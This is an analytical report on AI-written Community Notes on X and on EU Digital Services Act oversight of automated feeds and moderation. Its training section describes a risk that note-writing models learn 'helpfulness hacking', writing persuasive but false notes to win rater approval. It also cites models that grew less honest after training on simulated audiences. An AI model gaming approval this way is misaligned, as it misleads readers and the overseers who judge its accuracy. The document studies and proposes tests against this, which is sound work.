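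The model's advantage also depended on the rater's politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. The notes' sources may be part of the reason. The model cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human writers did, and they more often cited posts on X.

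Language models save time by proposing notes sooner. By June 2026, when X's AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, X's writer was first 60% of the time. Rating takes about as long for AI notes as for human ones. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Mistakes that raters catch and mistakes that spread

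None of these figures measures accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but that study was published in 2024, before AI writers joined. R Street and Columbia Journalism Review describe individual AI errors without estimating how common they are.

Volunteer raters stop some false AI-written notes. They voted down one that claimed an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended. The model that wrote it apparently lacked information about his second term.

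A false note can spread even if raters never approve it, because the rating system controls only what appears under a post, and contributors can still read the drafts. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston showed footage from 2017. The footage was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

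A more common complaint is that AI notes correct things that need no correction. R Street found that raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their negative ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of their negative ratings of human notes. One note accurately stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker saw the same weakness in their own model, which often took jokes and opinions literally.

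### Training on raters' approval

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training models on the ratings, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model predicts how different kinds of raters would judge a draft note. The bridging formula turns those predictions into an expected score, and the writing model trains to raise that score. El and Zou's models became less honest in most of their tests after similar training on simulated audiences, but in this method a note has to please people on both sides.

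Li and colleagues, who include members of X's team, acknowledge several dangers. A model might learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that are persuasive but wrong. Its notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style. People might lose interest in writing notes, and there might be more drafts than volunteers can rate.

X has since adopted a version of this training. CN Grok, one of the two models in the Community Writer, received extra training on data about what raters had found helpful. Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each. Another model then predicts whether raters will approve the chosen note. Rater approval is therefore the target during training, drafting and selection, and it also determines how many notes the writer can publish.

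Bridging offers some protection, because a note that appeals to only one side will fail. But both sides may accept a mistake that neither has reason to doubt. If a note confidently gives the wrong year for a photograph of a flooded street and links to a plausible article, conservatives and liberals may both rate it helpful.

X's writer has one check that could catch this. A separate model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources. If the note says a photograph is old, the source must contain the same photograph. This tests the evidence directly, but Miller and colleagues don't report how many errors it catches. They evaluate the writer by approval, views, speed and the number of ratings used, so a model that had learned to persuade raters of false claims could do well on every measure.

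The Community Writer's output would allow a better test. On a random 10% of posts, it could submit a second note by Grok 4.20, which lacks CN Grok's special training, if both models had produced an acceptable note. Fact-checkers could then judge each pair without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes got more approval but were no more accurate, that would suggest the training had mainly taught it to please raters.

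Li and colleagues also suggest that developers could prevent blandness by rewarding drafts that try a new style or approach. To help volunteer raters spot errors, one model could argue against a note while another defended it. This debate would help least when both models missed the same errors as the note's writer. Nobody appears to have tested either idea on live notes.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts up to early May. The suggestions improved the notes, most clearly when they challenged the draft's main claim. But only 1.8% of the notes reached the public, so at most about 3% of the posts received a public note this way.

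A lack of ratings seems to be a large part of the problem. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. X scores each version as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues propose carrying some of the earlier ratings forward and reminding the original raters to return. Three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so even a modest improvement could extend the programme's coverage.

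### Spending volunteers' time

The feared overload hasn't shown up in the average number of ratings per visible note. In R Street's data, volunteers gave 304 ratings for every visible AI note and 908 for every visible human one. In June, X's AI writer received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of the visible notes, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per visible note as all other writers combined.

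Part of this saving comes from deleting drafts that get poor early ratings. A model checks the ratings on X's notes every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This spares other volunteers the effort of rating the note, but it also means that a prediction can rule out a note that only three people have judged. The model accounts for which side the ratings come from, and it deletes only the writer's own notes.

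Unneeded notes still waste a lot of effort. Volunteers marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in the seven months R Street studied. R Street assumes each rating takes a minute and a half, which adds up to about 6,900 hours.

R Street proposes sending volunteers first to notes by writers with a good record. It estimates that if people fully reviewed the 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, another 6,193 notes would appear. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, and volunteers can skip a note that doesn't seem helpful. X already steers raters this way to some extent. According to Miller and colleagues, its notifications to raters give priority to "top writers", who need a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more approved notes than rejected ones. They don't report how much this helps. Steering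 raters more strongly could direct more attention to the few large AI writers that already dominate the programme.

There may not be enough volunteers to judge the notes. Indicator reports that fewer people took part in 2025, and that the number who wrote at least one note in a month fell by 8.4%. AI writers can't be the main cause, since they arrived late in the year. But if people also rate less, each remaining rater has more influence, including those who act in bad faith. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already appeared on X, and it lost its approved status about a day after it was proposed.

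### Meta's version

Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Outsiders know much less about how well Meta's notes work than about X's, because the studies of AI writers all rely on notes and ratings that X publishes. A comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025) says that its analysis of X's notes was possible only because X publishes this data, and calls for platforms to be transparent and give access to their data. It adds that X began testing a new way of combining ratings in November 2025, after public criticism that notes appeared too slowly. Researchers would need individual ratings and the times notes appeared, which X already provides, to find out whether Meta's raters catch false notes or whether its notes reach people in time.

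## The EU's Digital Services Act as a check on automated feeds and moderation

X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes by choice and could stop at any time. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some kinds of openness compulsory and also requires services to explain decisions, hear appeals and limit the harm their feeds do. Some of these rules apply to almost any service that hosts users' posts. The strictest apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, both designates these very large platforms and search engines and enforces the Act against them (Peers, 2026). It can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

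The Act applies whether a person or a program makes a decision. It can also cover language models as products. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its list of designated services.

### The duties and the incentives behind them

The table lists the duties that matter most when a platform delegates ranking or moderation to a model. Articles 34 to 40 apply only to very large services.

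| Duty | Incentive it counters | What a platform must show if a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for each restriction (Article 17) | Removing posts cheaply and silently | The facts and rule behind the decision, and whether software found the post or made the decision |
| Handling of complaints (Article 20) | Letting a model confirm its own mistakes | That qualified staff supervise the answer and software alone doesn't decide it |
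| Main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Keeping the feed's objective vague | Which criteria matter most, and why |
| A feed without profiling (Article 38) | Basing every feed on users' behaviour | At least one option that works without a profile of the user |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Ignoring harm that costs the platform nothing | A yearly assessment, another before any launch likely to have a critical effect on risks, and effective countermeasures |
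| Independent audit (Article 37) | Overstating compliance | Records and access that let an outside auditor check the claims |
| Data for researchers (Article 40) | Keeping unwelcome evidence inside the company | Public data for qualifying researchers, and internal data for those whom regulators have vetted |

Systemic risks, in the Act's sense, include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, health or minors.

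Article 17 covers demotion as well as removal, but only if the platform acts because it thinks a post is illegal or breaks its rules. X must give the author a reason if its labelling service demotes a post as a violation, but not if Phoenix ranks the same post low because it predicts few likes, even though the author may lose as many readers. The reason needn't include the model's name or its prompt. A model can write a fluent explanation for every removal, but the explanation may be made up, as OpenAI warns about gpt-oss-safeguard.

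Article 20 gives users six months to complain, free of charge. It also prevents platforms in the EU from letting a model alone decide appeals about single posts, whereas Meta's public assurances leave open who reviews them. The wording is still loose enough that a reviewer who sees the model's verdict and approves it within five seconds has arguably taken part in the decision. A platform could show that its reviewers do more than this by reporting how often they overrule the model on appeal.

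Under Article 21, a user who loses an appeal to the platform can take the dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays its fees if the user wins. This makes wrongful removals more expensive, though probably not by much. If one wrongful removal in 1,000 led to such a case and each case cost the platform €100, the average cost of a wrongful removal would rise by ten cents.

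Article 27 works better for older rankers than for learned ones. A company that ranks content by a weighted sum can list the main terms and explain their relative importance, and X has gone further by publishing its weights. If a company uses a learned reward like Kuaishou's, it could truthfully name likes and viewing time as its main parameters while the trade-off between them stayed hidden in a neural network.

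Few people use the feed that Article 38 guarantees. A Commission official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, which would be about 270,000 of the 135.9 million monthly EU users on the Commission's list. Most users may prefer the personalised feed, or they may not know they have a choice. Either way, the duty changes little for people who stay with the default. X's Following feed could serve as the Article 38 option only if its ranking ignored the user's own history, so the 2025 news report that X had begun ranking that feed by algorithm matters legally as well as to researchers.

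### Reading the moderation statistics

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This addresses part of the complaint by Meta's employees that its models misread context outside English, since readers can see poor results in Hungarian even when the average is good. It doesn't help people who write in Arabic or Turkish, which aren't official EU languages. The Act itself doesn't define an error, so two companies with the same published rate may have counted different things.

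Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. Each entry records whether software found the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, so anyone can calculate the automated share. Like TikTok's figure for automated removals, this share doesn't measure accuracy. It also provides little information about language models, because a program that recognises an exact copy of a known illegal image and a model that interprets a joke both count as automated.

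Platforms also report how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. The reversal rate is not an error rate, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those affected. Suppose a platform removes one million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, which is an error rate of 5%. If appealing is easy, 20% of the wrongly treated authors appeal and 1% of the others do. If it is hard, those shares fall to 2% and 0.1%. Assuming every appeal is decided correctly, the reversal rate is about 51% in both cases.

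| | Easy appeals, accurate review | Easy appeals, review misses half the errors | Hard appeals, accurate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 19,500 | 19,500 | 1,950 |
| Reversals | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 26% | 51% |
| Wrong removals that stand | 40,000 | 45,000 | 49,000 |

The error rate is 5% in every column. A platform could halve its reversal rate by reviewing appeals less carefully. If it made appealing harder, it would report the same rate while correcting far fewer mistakes. Outside bodies see an even more selective group, the people who persisted after a first refusal. If a body rules for the user because the platform never sent it the post, that also counts as a reversal, although nobody has judged the post.

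High reversal rates are still useful as a warning. If a platform reverses half of the appealed decisions in one category and a tenth in another, the first category deserves a closer look. But measuring an error rate requires an independently judged random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

### X's fine and its move to a Grok-based recommender

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking buyers' identities, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and failed to give researchers access to public data. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the ticks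 exposed users to impersonation scams and that the archive's faults kept researchers from examining potential threats.

None of the three breaches concerns how X ranks posts or which ones it removes. The finding on research data is indirectly relevant to both, because outsiders need such data to measure what the feed promotes. Milli and colleagues and the teams that ran the later experiments on X had to collect people's feeds through browser extensions.

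X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine in February 2026, arguing that the Commission had violated its due process rights. The case was still pending in September. X has also taken steps to comply. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to widen researchers' access, subject to an independent audit, and X now labels the ticks "premium", according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

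The cases on X's language models are at an earlier stage. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The same day, it extended its December 2023 investigation of X's recommender to cover the platform's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system", according to a statement quoted in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

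That phrase could cover both Phoenix, which ranks posts, and Grox, which reads and labels them. A useful risk assessment would treat them separately, because Phoenix may promote hostility while Grox may demote harmless posts by mistake. To assess Phoenix, X could have run the old and new rankers on the same users before the switch and compared how much hostile or sexualised material each selected.

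The Commission is also asking whether X assessed Grok's features before launching them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites a platform's duty to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying any feature with a critical impact on the platform's risks. This duty counters the incentive to launch features first and fix them later, which is strong when a company can replace a ranking model in weeks. By early November, the Commission's list showed no preliminary findings on Grok or X's recommender.

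### TikTok, viewing time and the "not interested" button

The Commission's case against TikTok examines feed design more closely than any of its other cases. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender made the app addictive. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case and lets the company respond, so it doesn't establish a breach. In a statement to Gizmodo, TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

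On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about the recommender itself, concerning "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or weight loss gets more and more of them. Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, and that its efforts to diversify the feed don't reduce the repetition enough. The Commission suggests relying more on what users say they want, no longer using viewing time as a signal, making the controls easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

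A made-up formula can show how the problem arises and how the first two remedies would work. Suppose a feed adds 0.02 points for each second of predicted viewing time and subtracts the predicted chance that the viewer will press "not interested".

| | Dieting video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Chance of "not interested" | 30% | 2% |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.38 |
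| Score with "not interested" counted double | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.30 | −0.02 |

Either change puts the cooking video first. Dropping viewing time is more drastic, because the feed would have much less information about viewers who press no buttons. Giving more weight to what viewers ask for would keep that information while letting a clear request override it.

X moved in the opposite direction a month earlier, when Musk announced models that better predict how long people will read. If the Commission confirms the finding against TikTok, the same reasoning could well apply to X's feed, although the finding doesn't bind X.

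The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risk inadequately or did too little about it, not that its feed made particular people ill. This standard is lower than the one researchers face, which is sensible because TikTok holds most of the data. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of X's algorithm on wellbeing, but it is weak evidence for TikTok's defence because an average over adults could miss serious harm to a few vulnerable teenagers. For its February findings, the Commission drew on published research and internal TikTok data, which outsiders can't yet assess. One official told reporters that the inquiry focused on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence on mental health was strongest.

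TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok could support its claim about user control by publishing how a typical feed changes in the days after someone presses "not interested".

### Meta's feeds and its appeals process

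In July 2026 the Commission made similar findings about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) states in its headline that the apps violate the Act, but the Commission's own list records the finding as preliminary. As part of the same case, the Commission is also still investigating how visible Meta makes political content.

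In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of commitments from Meta in the case legally binding, with four months to carry them out. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Those who appeal will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files.

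The text box may matter because it gives appeal reviewers new information. If a model has mistaken a quoted insult for an attack, the user will be able to write "I was reporting what a man shouted at me". The change could also raise Meta's reversal rate even if its models get no worse, because reviewers would have better grounds for correcting mistakes.

### Who writes the reports and who pays the auditors

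Platforms write their own risk assessments and can leave out important risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that X produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, although the chatbot was built into the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Users then generated and shared at least 23,000 such images with Grok.

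One argument for self-assessment is that nobody outside the company knows its systems well enough to write the first draft. A regulator can then challenge the draft, as the Commission did with TikTok's. But that correction came years after the investigation began, and this process depends on the regulator noticing what the company omitted. Vergnolle wants the Commission to decide which connected services a platform must include, which would at least prevent the simplest omission.

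Auditors face a conflict of interest because the platform selects and pays them. Article 37 limits the conflict by banning fees that depend on the result, capping an auditor's tenure at ten years, and excluding firms that recently sold the platform related services. Companies pay for audits of their accounts under similar rules, but financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply. The DSA requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is much harder to check. A yearly audit may also describe a system that is no longer in use. Meta, for example, changed the model behind its moderation within a few months.

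### Slow cases

inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings up to early December 2026 and only three fined companies. Besides X, the Commission fined the online shops Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). No social network has yet received a fine for how its feed ranks posts. TikTok has faced five sets of preliminary findings without a fine, and the one on rabbit holes came two years and eight months after the Commission opened its investigation.

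The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not penalties for their own sake. Both points have some merit. In October 2026, the General Court upheld the Commission's designation of the adult site Stripchat, ruling that the Commission could rely on the audience figures available in 2023 even though later revisions put the site below the threshold (PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*). The changes to Meta's appeals process came from a settlement. But Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make them, almost three years after the case began. In the meantime, users have had to appeal without being able to explain themselves, while language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests.

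### Pressure to remove too much, and the American objections

A platform that risks a fine for reducing harm too little may remove or demote anything doubtful. Language models make this easy, because an engineer can lower a threshold for millions of posts at once. As a counterweight, Article 14 of the Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression when they enforce their rules, and authors have the right to an explanation and an appeal. But an author has to notice the restriction and respond, while a regulator can examine a whole category of harmful posts at once. Publishing error rates for wrongful removals and missed violations side by side would make overreaction easier to spot.

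The US government objects more broadly. President Trump called X's fine censorship, and the State Department later sanctioned five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to join X's court case, accusing the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and that the court will decide (ETV Bharat, *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X*, 2026).

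The charge of censorship is a weak criticism of this fine. X had to change a label and open its data, but it didn't have to remove any user's posts. The charge is stronger against the duties on systemic risk, because the Commission wants TikTok to recommend fewer videos about sadness or dieting to some people, and those videos are legal. The remedies it proposes mostly avoid judging what the videos say. Giving more weight to "not interested" feedback lets each viewer decide, and a person who wants videos about grief could still get them. Requiring a model to label and demote "sad" content for everyone would be much closer to the censorship critics fear.

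### British and American law

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also relies on risk assessments, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but it concentrates on illegal content and protecting children. The regulator, Ofcom, expects risky recommenders to keep harmful material out of children's feeds. For adults, the law imposes no general duty to reduce systemic risks from legal content, and it doesn't require a feed without profiling or a yearly independent audit, although Ofcom can demand a report from an outside expert. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post and for moderating it in good faith. The Constitution also limits regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry and promote as protected expression when those choices follow its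 own content standards. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, which is close to how Phoenix works. American regulators have had more success with privacy law. TikTok and its parent company agreed to pay $400 million, roughly three times the fine on X, to settle a US lawsuit over children's privacy, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*.
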